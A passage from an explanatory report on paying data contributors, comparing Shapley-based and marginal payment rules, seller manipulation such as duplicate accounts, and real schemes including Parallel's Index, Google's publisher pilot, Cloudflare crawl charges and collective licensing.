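The design also makes it harder to cheat with a decoy task, because the market trains each member's model to do well on that member's task and badly on everyone else's. In a test with ten parties who each wanted to recognise two handwritten digits, the models were right 92% to 95% of the time on their own pair and never right on pairs that shared no digit with it.

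However, only people who want a model can take part. Hospitals might want one, but a photographer selling pictures or a villager reading sentences aloud would be paying for something they have no use for.

### Changing what counts as a contribution

Falconer and colleagues keep the Shapley value but change the value function. They train one model on all the columns, then value a group by keeping its columns and filling the others with random values from their normal range. The usual method trains a separate model on each group, so a copy earns credit in groups that lack the original. With a single model, a copy that gets no weight earns nothing, because replacing its values doesn't change the model's output.

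They tested the method on simulated output from nine wind farms in South Carolina, where one farm pays for the others' readings to improve its forecast an hour ahead. When one of the selling farms added four copies of its data, its share of the revenue rose under the ordinary method but stayed the same under theirs. With their method, the other sellers lost nothing and the market still paid out the full sum. Under the MIT penalty, that farm earned much less even before it copied its data, because neighbouring farms get similar wind.

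This is compatible with the MIT proof because Falconer and colleagues define a copy as the original plus random noise. With enough data, a model can learn to rely on the cleaner column. If A's copy is exact, nothing distinguishes it from B's column, and the proof applies again. Falconer and colleagues acknowledge that payments can go wrong when columns overlap heavily and there are few observations, and that other problems remain before anyone could use such markets. The method doesn't work as it stands for people who sell rows, because a model has an input for each column but not for each patient.

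### Grouping similar data, and sellers who split theirs

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a market that works with rows of data. The market groups near-identical records into clusters, calculates a Shapley value for each cluster, and divides that value among the accounts in it. In a simulation with eight sellers of 60 records each, the ordinary Shapley value gave a seller who spread duplicates over several accounts 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly, while the clustered version gave them 0.96 times that amount.

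Clusters don't solve the three-person case. A's two accounts and B's one form a single cluster worth 60, and an equal split among accounts gives A 40 and B 20, as before. A better split would require knowing that A owns two of the accounts. Burnat and Davidson recognise this weakness and prefer to split the value according to the number of distinct records each seller owns, when that number can be established.

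The market must also decide how similar two records have to be to count as the same. If the test is too loose, it treats honest sellers' distinct records as duplicates and underpays the sellers. The right setting varies with the data. In the experiments, a strict threshold worked for photos but failed for news text. If the developer trains the final model on the raw uploads, duplicates can distort the model even when the payments are right.

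A seller can also gain without copying anything, by splitting data among several accounts. In the first section, D's medical images and E's diagnoses were worth 100 together and nothing apart, so each had a Shapley value of 50. If D puts the left half of every scan in one account and the right half in another, and the model needs both halves, all three accounts are essential and each earns 33.3, so D gets 66.7. With ten slices, D would get 90.9. No similarity check would catch this, because the slices don't resemble each other. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a seller who split data three ways earned about 1.6 times what honest selling would have earned, with or without clusters. They prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to accounts and always prevent sellers from gaining by using false names.

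Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, address splitting by sellers who each contribute many records. They call this a shell company attack, and it threatens the group payments that the previous section favoured for needing less computation. They instead calculate a Shapley value for every record and add up each seller's total, which stays the same however the seller or anyone else divides their records among accounts. They prove that this is the only rule that meets their fairness conditions. It doesn't stop copying, since a copied record counts as a new one. It also needs more computation than valuing groups, though they reduce the extra work with a shortcut that estimates a seller's total directly.

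### Sellers the market leaves out

Honest sellers can also lose out if the market doesn't need their data. A buyer in the three-person example needs only one copy of the recording. If the market supplies A's data and C's, A earns 60 and B earns nothing, even though B's copy would have served the buyer equally well. In *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) propose a minimum payment for each seller. With a minimum of 30 each, the market could send A's recording to half of its buyers and B's to the other half.

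Finding the most profitable way to do this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Joseph and colleagues' quicker method guarantees only a fraction of the best possible revenue and of each minimum payment, and the fraction shrinks as the number of sellers grows. It applies to data that overlaps, but not to columns that are worth more in combination. They leave dishonest sellers to future work. This is a large gap, because a minimum payment per seller gives A a reason to open a second account.

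### Why marketplaces sell by volume

No one appears to have run the MIT design with paying customers. Agarwal and colleagues proved theorems but reported no trial, and Ohrimenko and colleagues tested a prototype on images of digits.

Real marketplaces work very differently. *Try Before You Buy* (Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2020) surveyed more than 75 marketplaces. In almost all of them, buyers had to decide based on the seller's description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. Buyers often compared offers by the number of records. The survey is six years old, but the newer schemes in earlier sections also tend to measure data by quantity, such as minutes for Neon and pictures for Shutterstock.

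Pricing by volume is practical because both sides know the volume before the sale and can measure it with almost no effort. In the MIT design, the logistics company has to give the market its demand history and gets back predictions for one task. A company that buys the files can keep its plans private and train as many models as its licence allows. It also doesn't have to trust the market's measurement of accuracy, which determines the bill in the MIT design.

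Paying per record also stops sellers from gaining by splitting their data across accounts, because ten records earn the same in one account or five. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, splitting brought no gain under pay per record, though duplicates still raised the seller's pay by 77%. Copying takes money from more sellers under pay per record than under the Shapley value. In the table, A's extra copy reduces C's pay as well as B's.

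Azcoitia and Laoutaris propose a compromise: the marketplace tests the buyer's method once on each dataset, instead of on every possible combination, inside a closed system that doesn't let the buyer copy the data. In their simulations, buyers with these scores chose almost as well as buyers with complete information, as long as each extra dataset added less than the one before. But separate scores don't show overlaps between datasets. In the three-person example, the scores would be 60, 60 and 40, and a buyer could easily pay for the recording twice. A version that retests the remaining datasets after each purchase avoids this but requires more tests.

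A buyer who receives data files can also resell copies, a problem the MIT design avoids by supplying only predictions. *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (2026) observes that most models of data markets leave out resale. It describes an earlier proposal that records each resale on a blockchain and passes a fixed fraction of the income back to the original contributors. That works only for resales within the system.

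## A 2026 model of contributors who can opt out

The MIT design leaves out participation costs, but many contributors will stay away if the payment doesn't cover those costs. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies how a platform should pay such people. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google, focuses on sites such as YouTube but also applies its model to people who supply data.

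In the model, a platform has a fixed budget, and each contributor decides alone whether to join. The platform doesn't know anyone's cost. It announces a rule that sets payments based only on who joins and what their data is worth. Contributors don't report their costs, so they can't exaggerate them as they could in Dealer. The researchers considered using an auction, but judged repeated auctions impractical for a large platform.

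### Two rules for sharing the budget

Suppose that a group *S* joins and the budget is *M*. The paper compares these two payments to contributor *i*:

$$\text{Shapley rule: } M\,\frac{\phi_i(S)}{v(S)} \qquad\qquad \text{marginal rule: } M\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}$$

*v* is the value function, and φ is the Shapley value, calculated using only the people who joined. Under the Shapley rule, the platform always pays out the whole budget. Under the marginal rule, it never exceeds the budget if the data has diminishing returns, meaning a contributor adds no more value to a large group than to a smaller group within it. The platform keeps anything left over.

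An outcome is stable, or a pure Nash equilibrium, if nobody could gain by changing their own decision while everyone else's stays the same. Here, that means everyone who joined receives at least their cost, and anyone who stayed out would receive no more than their cost by joining.

In the three-person example, suppose the budget is 100 and each person's cost is 10. Under the Shapley rule, the only stable outcome is that all three join and receive 30, 30 and 40. Under the marginal rule, A and B would each receive nothing if both joined, because each one's recording makes the other's unnecessary, so one of them leaves. If it is A, B's payment rises to 60, because the model's value would fall from 100 to 40 without B. A would receive nothing for coming back.

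| | Shapley rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | A, B and C | C, and either A or B |
| Payments | 30, 30 and 40 | 40 to C, 60 to the other |
| Value of the model | 100 | 100 |
| Combined participation costs | 30 | 20 |
| Contributors' total gain after costs | 70 | 80 |

The Shapley rule wastes 10 here, and can waste much more when many people hold the same data. If sixty people held the recording, five of them would join and receive 12 each, and a sixth would only break even by joining. The five would spend 50 in total to supply a recording that one person could supply for 10.

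The marginal rule avoids this waste but pays one owner 60 and the other nothing for identical data. The owner who stays gets the money, so each would prefer to wait for the other to leave. If A and B tossed a coin to decide who stays, each would gain 25 on average, compared with 20 under the Shapley rule. But they would have to know about each other, and strangers with similar photos usually don't.

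Which rule is fairer depends on what contributors give up. If A and B each have to travel to photograph the same bridge, it makes sense to discourage one of the trips, and the person who stays home loses nothing. If they recorded a private conversation, B's upload exposes A's words too. A then loses privacy without being paid, like Mina in the example of the two sisters, so equal payments seem much fairer.

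### How Shapley payments can fail to settle

Anagnostides and colleagues found that Shapley payments don't always allow a stable outcome in this model, though they do in many related problems. This matters in practice because the start-up Parallel already uses estimated Shapley values to pay publishers.

Their counterexample has four contributors, here called W, X, Y and Z, and the figures below are one version of it scaled to a budget of 60. Alone, their data is worth 20, 17, 48 and 41. Overlaps reduce a group's value by 2 if it includes both W and X, 5 for X and Y, 10 for X and Z, and 31 for Y and Z. The participation costs are 15, 10, 12 and 20. Y always gains by joining, but the other three can go round in a circle:

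| Already in | Next move | Payment to the mover if in | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, Y | X joins | 10.38 | 10 |
| W, X, Y | W leaves | 14.62 | 15 |
| X, Y | Z joins | 20.50 | 20 |
| X, Y, Z | X leaves | 9.50 | 10 |
| Y, Z | W joins | 15.38 | 15 |
| W, Y, Z | Z leaves | 19.62 | 20 |

The last move leaves W and Y, and the cycle repeats. No other group is stable either. Costs are a large part of the budget in this version, but the researchers prove that similar examples exist however small the costs are.

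The problem may matter less in practice than in theory. No one in the table gains more than 5% of their cost by moving, and that share is even smaller in the versions with lower costs. Anyone who finds it a nuisance to leave and rejoin would probably stay where they are.

### Why the marginal rule settles

Suppose the people who have joined have data worth *v*, and a newcomer with cost *c* would raise this to *v*′. The newcomer would receive *M*(*v*′ − *v*)/*v*′, which is more than *c* exactly when

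$$v'\left(1-\frac{c}{M}\right) > v$$

Joining therefore pays when the new value, reduced by the newcomer's cost as a fraction of the budget, is still higher than the old one. Applying the same reduction for everyone who has joined gives each group a score, which the paper calls a potential function:

$$\Phi(S) = v(S)\prod_{i\in S}\left(1-\frac{c_i}{M}\right)$$

Whenever the group has some value, a person gains by joining or leaving exactly when the move raises this score. Each such move raises the score, so no group can occur twice, and because the number of possible groups is finite, the moves must end. The proof requires every cost to be below the budget, but the platform doesn't need to calculate the score, which it couldn't do without knowing the costs.

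In the three-person example, the score is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9 when everyone joins and 100 × 0.9² = 81 after A leaves. No single move after that raises it. With W, X, Y and Z, the marginal rule leads to either W and Y, whose data is worth 68, or X and Y, whose data is worth 60.

The argument assumes that contributors join or leave one at a time. If A and B left at once, both would want to return, and if they returned at once, both would want to leave again. In the worst case, the number of moves needed to settle grows exponentially with the number of contributors.

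### The guarantee of about half

The researchers compare each stable outcome with the most valuable group whose combined costs fit within the budget, which a platform could aim for if it knew everyone's cost. If λ is the largest cost as a fraction of the budget, any stable outcome under the marginal rule is worth at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) as much as that group. This guarantee is almost 50% when the largest cost is below 1% of the budget, 47% when it is 10%, and a third when it is 50%.

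Each person who stays out does so because their data would add too little, at most *c*/(*M* − *c*) times the model's current value. The best group's costs add up to no more than the budget, so when each cost is small, its members who stayed out would together add at most about the model's current value. The best group's value is therefore at most about double the current one.

Outcomes this poor are possible. Suppose F has data worth 90 and no participation cost, and ten other people each have different data worth just under 10 and a participation cost of 10. With a budget of 100, F joins and receives the whole budget. Any one of the others would receive slightly less than 10 by joining, so they all stay out. The platform gets data worth 90 when it could have had almost 190, and it spends its whole budget on data F would have supplied for free.

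No fixed rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half. Suppose twenty people hold equally valuable data and the budget is 110. Ten of them have no cost and the other ten each have a cost of 10.5, but the platform can't tell which are which. Once the ten with no cost have joined, any rule that treats equals equally can pay an eleventh person at most 10, so the rest stay out, even though the budget would have covered their combined cost of 105. The researchers prove that the limit also holds for rules that treat people differently by name, as long as the rule always has a stable outcome.

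An equal split has no such guarantee. If twenty people with nearly worthless data and no costs join, a hospital with excellent data and a cost of 10 would receive 4.76 of the 100, so it would not join.

The marginal rule's guarantee also weakens when one contributor's cost is close to the whole budget. Anagnostides and colleagues propose that the platform, with probability one third, give the entire budget to the participant whose data is worth most alone, and otherwise use the marginal rule. This secures at least a third of the best value on average, if people who are indifferent choose what suits the platform.

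The problem is harder when a photographer can choose which of many pictures to upload. With *m* possible uploads, even the best randomized rules can guarantee only a fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/log *m*.

### Contributors who learn over repeated rounds

People rarely know enough about others' data and costs to work out a stable outcome. They can instead learn from experience, joining more often when joining has paid off. Over many rounds, simple learning methods lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody would have earned more on average by always joining or always staying out.

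When people keep coming and going in this way, the platform's average value is at least (1 − 2λ)/2 of the best, provided that λ, the largest cost as a share of the budget, is below one half. That is 49% when the largest cost is 1% of the budget and 40% when it is 10%. The result holds for both Shapley and marginal payments.

This guarantee covers only the platform's value, and contributors can do badly under it. Suppose the budget is 100 and two people hold different data, each worth 50 to the platform and costing its owner 60 to contribute. Someone who joins alone receives the whole budget and gains 40, but if both join, each receives 50 and loses 10. If both join in two thirds of rounds, and each joins alone in a sixth, their average gain is zero, and neither would do better by always staying out or always joining. The platform gets an average value of about 83, although its budget could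 fully cover the costs of only one person, whose data is worth 50.

Learning by trial also requires making the same decision repeatedly. It could work for someone who sells phone calls to Neon each week, but not for a patient who shares a medical file once, because withdrawing the file later doesn't undo the training.

### How well training data fits the assumptions

The results assume that the platform knows the value of any group of contributors. Even the marginal rule would require training 50,001 models for 50,000 contributors. Marginal contributions also varied almost at random between training runs in Wang and Jia's test, and payments that varied the same way could lead people to join or leave for no good reason.

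The platform also has to choose a measure of value. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) points out that accuracy, precision and several other measures are all defensible for a model that tells dogs from cats, but they can rank the same records differently. The marginal rule does avoid one problem that Diehl and Wilson raise, deciding what tiny groups are worth, because marginal contributions in a large group never depend on that choice.

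Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption for more data of the same kind. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) proves that the formulas developers commonly use to predict how models improve with more data have this property. Those formulas treat all records as equally good, though, and in the researchers' tests on photos, small well-chosen datasets outperformed larger poor ones. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a record's marginal contribution shrinks at a predictable rate as the dataset grows, but that the rate differs between records.

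The assumption holds less well for data of different kinds. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, fine-tuned language models on eight kinds of material, including mathematics, code and dialogue. Examples of the same kind tended to duplicate each other, but examples of different kinds were often worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

Both payment rules can fail badly with such data. D's medical images and E's diagnoses from the first section are worthless without each other. With a budget of 100 and costs of 10, neither would join alone, because the resulting model would be worthless and they would be paid nothing. An empty platform is therefore stable. If both did join, the platform would owe them twice its budget under the marginal rule.

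Anagnostides and colleagues also study a milder departure from diminishing returns, in which a group's value is the largest of several simple sums. For example, a platform may be able to build only one of several products, and each contributor's data adds a fixed amount to a product's value that depends on the product. They prove that no rule that tests a manageable number of groups can guarantee much more than 1/√*n* of the best value for *n* contributors, because the rule may miss a very valuable group. With 10,000 contributors, that is around 1% of the best value.

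The remaining assumption is that nobody's data makes the model worse. The paper shows that without it, no payment rule can guarantee an outcome with any value. Suppose a hospital has data worth 100 that costs 10 to contribute, and a second person can upload, at no cost, files that ruin the model. The second person never gains by leaving, because payments can't fall below zero. If the hospital would receive 10 or less when both contribute, it can stay out, which leaves only the harmful files. If it would receive more, both contribute and the model is ruined. Either way, there is a stable outcome worth nothing.

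Harmful data seems to be less of a problem for large models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the raw text. Adding documents with shuffled words even helped some of the larger models.

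Other evidence supports selecting data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad data. In Zhang, Wang and Li's experiments, 1,000 well-chosen examples improved a model more than the full pool of 50,000. The assumption is therefore safer for a large model with plenty of computing power than for a specialised one that a hospital consortium might train.

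Mohri and colleagues found little sign of seriously harmful text on the web, but they note that someone could create it, for instance by writing falsehoods that look like high-quality text. A marketplace that pays for uploads would probably attract more such text than the open web does. It would need to test data and refuse some of it, as Castro Fernandez's platform for consortia does. The platform in this model, however, must accept everyone who joins.

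## Parallel's Index and payment at the moment of use

Parallel Web Systems sells web search to developers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 it launched Index, which pays the owners of web pages when its agents use those pages in a task. Index pays at inference, when a finished model does work for a customer, so the payment doesn't depend on what the model learned in training.

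Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, founded Parallel, which investors valued at $2 billion in April 2026. MarTech Series' *Parallel Launches Index, A New Model For Compensating Content Owners* lists The Atlantic, the data company PitchBook and independent writers such as Packy McCormick among the first partners. Index pays whoever owns the site, so McCormick can keep the money, while a staff writer at The Atlantic depends on the magazine to pass on a share.

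### How Index sets a payment

Parallel (2026) bases each payment on an estimate of the source's Shapley value. A page earns more if it is hard to replace or if an agent uses it in valuable work. Agrawal explains the idea in Sequoia Capital's interview *Parallel’s Parag Agrawal*. Parallel can withhold a page, run the agent again and check whether the result gets worse. If it does, the company can ask how much extra computing would restore the quality. If a cent's worth of computing would restore it, the page is worth about a cent.

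On this reasoning, a page is never worth more than the cost of doing without it. In the first section's example, C's data adds 40, but if an agent could find the same information elsewhere by spending 5 more on searching, C's page would be worth only 5, which is roughly what a buyer in a competitive market would pay. Payments could therefore fall as agents get cheaper and better at searching, even if the pages stay just as useful.

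Agrawal said that a full Shapley calculation might cost several dollars in computing to find that an owner is due one dollar. His solution is to run simulations on some tasks and train models on the results to estimate the values for other tasks.

The customer's task also affects the price. Agrawal's example is that a banker's agent would pay more to read a page than his retired father's would, because the banker's work is worth more.

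### What Parallel has not disclosed

Any site owner can enter a web address on Index and see which queries the site helps to answer, how often agents refer to it and how unusual its contribution is. Parallel does not seem to have published the formula, the accuracy of its estimates, the size of the pool or any payouts. When Bloomberg Tech asked Agrawal where the monetary figure came from, he explained the Shapley value but did not give an amount.

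The source of the money is unclear. Parallel ties payments to the value of agents' work, but Fortune, a member of Index, describes them as a share of ad revenue.

Agrawal came closest to giving a figure for the pool, though only a hypothetical one. He suggested that if 2% to 10% of spending on inference for office work went to web data, the total would exceed today's web data businesses, excluding closed platforms such as Facebook. At those rates, the sources for a task that costs $1 in computing would share 2 to 10 cents. He expected a wide range of owners to receive meaningful payments within 12 to 24 months.

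Parallel's current prices leave little room for that. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) reports prices that work out at about a tenth of a cent for each page Parallel extracts. Even if Parallel gave all of that to the page's owner, the payment would be a tenth of the cent in Agrawal's example. Larger payments would have to come from Parallel's more expensive products or from other companies' agents, which it hopes to include later.

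### One answer from three pages

Suppose a customer asks an agent why a factory closed and how many jobs were lost. A's and B's pages both explain that the factory lost its main customer, and C's page gives the number of jobs. The explanation is worth 60 to the customer and the job figure is worth 40, so the Shapley values are again 30, 30 and 40. If the task costs $1 and its sources share 5 cents, A and B receive 1.5 cents each and C receives 2. Calculating this exactly would require running the agent on the six other combinations of pages, at a cost of up to $6.

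*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares three payment rules for facts that several publishers report: sharing equally, paying whoever published first, and paying only for indispensable contributions. The table assumes that A published before B.

| Rule | A | B | C | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| First to publish | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Indispensable pages only | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

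Paying the first publisher rewards original reporting, which costs more than rewriting another outlet's story. In the paper's data, established outlets with large newsgathering operations received 42% of the payments under equal sharing and 46% to 50% under the first-publication rule. The difference is smaller than the table might suggest, perhaps because established outlets also repeat each other's stories.

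The payer can't apply any of these rules properly from only the pages an agent retrieved. If the agent finds B's page but not A's, B looks like the sole source and collects the whole 60. The paper therefore proposes a shared index of which publishers reported each fact and when.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids rerunning the agent. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points, gives each a weight and scores how well each page supports each point. The method values a group of pages by the best support any page in the group gives each point. Suppose B's page gives only a vague account of the lost customer and supports that point half as well as A's. A and B then split the half of that point's value that both pages support, receiving 15 each, and A alone receives the other 30. The payments are 45, 15 and 40.

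On one set of test questions, this method took 5.4% of the text processing that exact Shapley values required. The pages it picked overlapped closely with those human annotators marked as relevant, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It agreed less closely with the exact Shapley rankings, so it is better evidence of which pages deserve payment than of how much each deserves.

### Why an answer is easier to divide than a model

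Removing a page from an answer takes one more run of the agent, which may last seconds or minutes, whereas removing a record from a model requires retraining, because the record's influence is spread through the model's parameters. Parallel also has a list of the pages its agent read and knows what the customer paid for the task, so it doesn't have to guess how a product's revenue depends on a test score, as Data Shapley requires.

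The advantage shrinks as agents read more. According to Fortune, an agent can draw on dozens or hundreds of sources for a task, too many to test every combination. Two runs on the same pages can also produce different answers, so a small change in quality may be chance. These errors matter less than in training, because many of them cancel out for an owner whose pages appear in thousands of answers. The finding that Shapley payments may never settle into a stable outcome still applies.

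### What goes unpaid

Index pays nothing for what a model learned in training. A novelist whose books improved a model's prose, or a programmer whose forum posts taught it to fix code, earns nothing unless an agent reads their pages again.

Training can also reduce what a page earns later. Agrawal said Parallel prefers to collect pages that model developers have skipped, because a page is not useful to an agent whose model has already learned it. If A's and B's pages were in the training data, an agent could explain the lost customer without reading either. Withholding the pages would change nothing, so both would earn 0. MaxShapley would still credit them, because it checks whether a page supports the answer, not whether the model needed it. That seems fairer, but only if the agent retrieves the page.

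Sites that haven't joined also earn nothing. Their owners can see on Index that agents use their pages, but for now they can only register interest in becoming partners. Parallel collects pages from the open web and sells access to them, as do rivals such as Exa. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc., which publishes *People* and *InStyle*, told Pachal that such companies "do not create things, they resell things." Finding the right thousand words among billions of pages is valuable work that justifies a fee for the search, but it doesn't show that Parallel should get the pages for free.

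### Royalties for each generated work

Other researchers want to pay the owners of training data whenever a model produces something. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose a Shapley royalty share. If *x* is a finished picture or text, then

$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}, \qquad \text{share}_i=\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}$$

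Here *p* with the subscript *S* is the probability that a model trained on the data of the owners in *S* would produce *x*. The subscript ∅ means that the model was trained on none of the owners' data. An owner whose data makes *x* more likely has a positive Shapley value φ, and the scheme counts negative values as zero.

Wang and colleagues tested this on paintings by four artists, logos from four brands and five collections of text. They used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for an existing model, because training each version from scratch would have cost too much. Even so, four owners require 15 fine-tuned versions and five require 31. A developer could reuse the versions for every later work, and the researchers suggest valuing only a sample of sales. They expect the scheme to suit a handful of large owners and warn that small owners' shares would be tiny and noisy.

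The shares usually went to the right owners. Van Gogh's paintings earned the most when the model imitated Van Gogh, and a collection of medical abstracts earned the most for a medical abstract. But the image model had already trained on a large collection of web images, so the test measured only what fine-tuning added.

The results were less sensible when none of the owners had contributed much. Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos from a model fine-tuned on Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google logos, and the four brands received nearly equal shares. They present this as a strength because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But if the whole royalty were paid out, each brand would collect about a quarter of it for a logo it had almost nothing to do with. This happens because each contribution is divided by the total, which turns four negligible contributions into four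 large shares. A developer could avoid this by paying out less when the owners' data barely changed how likely the model was to generate the work.

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem by dividing a generated picture's revenue among the owners of the training images, the makers of the models, the people who fine-tuned and combined them, and the writer of the prompt. It applies each owner's licence terms and pays through contracts that run automatically on a blockchain. In one test, one of the models supplied a clay-animation style that barely showed in the picture. The ordinary Shapley value still gave that model 5% of the credit for its stage, while AME gave it 1.2% because it puts little weight on what weak contributors add to very small groups.

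The researchers compared how AME divided credit for another picture among 11 contributors with the judgments of 100 volunteers. AME's ranking of the contributors had a correlation of 0.84 with the volunteers' ranking, against 0.72 for the ordinary Shapley value. The comparison favors AME because the researchers had tuned its settings to human ratings. It also shows only that the payments look right to people, who may not know what influenced the picture.

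In the stage that combined the models, AME gave 64% of the credit to the person who did the combining, and the volunteers gave 62%. If people generally see generated pictures this way, a payment scheme based on their judgment would give photographers and painters a small share of the money.

### Google's pay-per-value programme

Google's AI contribution pilot is the largest scheme of this kind with reported payouts. It pays sites when their pages contribute "significantly" to answers in the Gemini app and Google's AI search features, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The Information first reported that about 100 publishers were being paid, in *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

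Rijo (2026) reports in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year, while a later one has received $50,000 to $60,000 so far. Several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments are less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. Sites on niche subjects such as anime and gaming tend to do better, which fits the idea that pages with few substitutes are worth more.

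A page earns money only if it shapes the answer while the model is writing. A page that only confirms a fact, or that Google links to afterwards, earns nothing. In the factory example, if the model wrote its explanation from A's page and used B's only to check it, only A would be paid. This undervalues B's page, because readers benefit from a second source.

Several large publishers have declined to join, hoping for a better offer. They earn nothing from the pilot in the meantime, though they may gain bargaining power.

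### Charges per page crawled

The simplest alternative is to charge an AI company each time its web-crawling program fetches a page. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes the version run by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. The publisher sets a price of at least a tenth of a cent per page, and Cloudflare bills the AI company and keeps an undisclosed share.

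At the minimum price, a million paid fetches earn a publisher $1,000 before Cloudflare's cut. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and matching it at that price would take 50 billion paid fetches a year. Publishers can charge more, but Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays.

The charge is the same whatever happens to the page afterwards. A company that keeps a copy pays once, however many answers it writes from that copy. It also pays for pages it never uses. Pachal cites AirOps research that found only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its answers. Cloudflare began moving to payment per use in July 2026, with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners.

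Crawlers that evade the gate pay nothing. The Financial Times reported that one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. At the minimum price, opening them all would have cost about $1,000.

### The collective licence

The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL, sells AI companies a blanket licence, in which a single fee covers everything its members publish. Its first licensee, Yahoo, uses the content in its AI search engine Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The fee rises with revenue, and publishers receive money according to how Yahoo uses their content. The collective's co-founder Doug Leeds declined to disclose the sum.

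Linking the fee to revenue lets a start-up license the same content as a large company and pay more as it grows. Publishers of any size can join, which removes a barrier that fixed-fee contracts create. But the licence pays only for Yahoo's use until other companies sign, and publishers outside the collective get nothing. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licences could earn publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, though no company has publicly agreed to pay close to that share.

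*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) treats crawl charges mainly as compensation that keeps good publishers open to AI companies for longer. A licence priced on a publisher's flow of new content does more to fund new work, because it pays nothing for the archive. By that reasoning, a share of revenue would do most for future journalism if the collective gave more weight to recent articles.

| Scheme | What earns money | Known sums | Who gets nothing |
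|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Estimated contribution to an agent's task | None published | Sites that aren't partners |
| Google's pilot | "Significant" contribution to an answer | Under $1,000 to over $1 million a year | Pages that only confirm facts, sites outside the pilot |
| Cloudflare's crawl charge | Each page fetched | From 0.1 cents a page | Publishers whose pages AI companies already hold |
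| Collective licence | Use by Yahoo's Scout | None published | Publishers outside the collective |

### When the payer measures the contribution

In Index and in Google's pilot, the company that owes the money also calculates how much it owes. Google's participants see a monthly total on a dashboard, but Google doesn't explain how it calculates the total or why it changes from month to month. One person described the programme to Davies and Guaglione as "quite black box", and critics see it more as legal cover than as serious payment. Google says this is an early pilot to learn how best to reward good content, on top of the traffic it already sends. That is a fair defence of small sums, but it doesn't explain why participants can't see the calculation.

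Agrawal compares Index to online advertising, where advertisers came to trust auctions once they could measure their own returns. The comparison works against him, because publishers have no independent figure for what their pages added to a banker's report, while advertisers can count their own sales. Agrawal says that owners would want to take part "if there was perfect information symmetry". He responds to the worry that publishers will depend on yet another middleman by saying that Index begins with transparency. Its dashboard gives owners more information than Google's does, but the figures still come from Parallel.

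Crawl charges avoid this problem because a publisher can match each charge to a request in its own server logs. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) extends the idea to a shared log, which creators can inspect to check their shares. It divides revenue by the type of each request and the amount of text sent, so a publisher could raise its pay by padding its articles. If A's page is eight times as long as B's or C's, and an agent reads all three once, A gets 80% of the revenue and the others get 10% each.

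Shi and colleagues propose that whoever runs the calculation put down a deposit and lose it if a random check finds a false result. Suppose a firm earns $10 for a calculation that costs $8 to do properly, and it could save $7.20 by faking the result. If auditors check 5% of results, the deposit must exceed $134 for honest work to be more profitable, ignoring any damage to the firm's reputation. If they check 20%, it must exceed $26. An auditor would still need access to the model and the customers' questions, which companies have commercial and privacy reasons to withhold.

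*Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (Keating, Torp and Smith, 2026) shows that an AI company could manipulate payments even if a neutral third party calculated them. In the paper's setup, the third party pays authors according to how strongly their work influences a model's output. The company can keep the value of that work while shifting the measured influence, and so the money, towards copyright-free data that it chooses. It can do this with ordinary training after the main run, without knowing exactly how the third party measures influence.

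Their attacks concern training data, but a company that pays at the moment of use can reduce what it owes more simply, by choosing what its agent reads. If a free website also explains why the factory lost its customer, the agent can read that page instead of A's and B's. The company's customer still gets an answer worth 100, but the company owes only C's 40. An auditor who checked the calculation would find nothing wrong, so the audit would also have to cover how the company ranks pages and whether it favours free ones.
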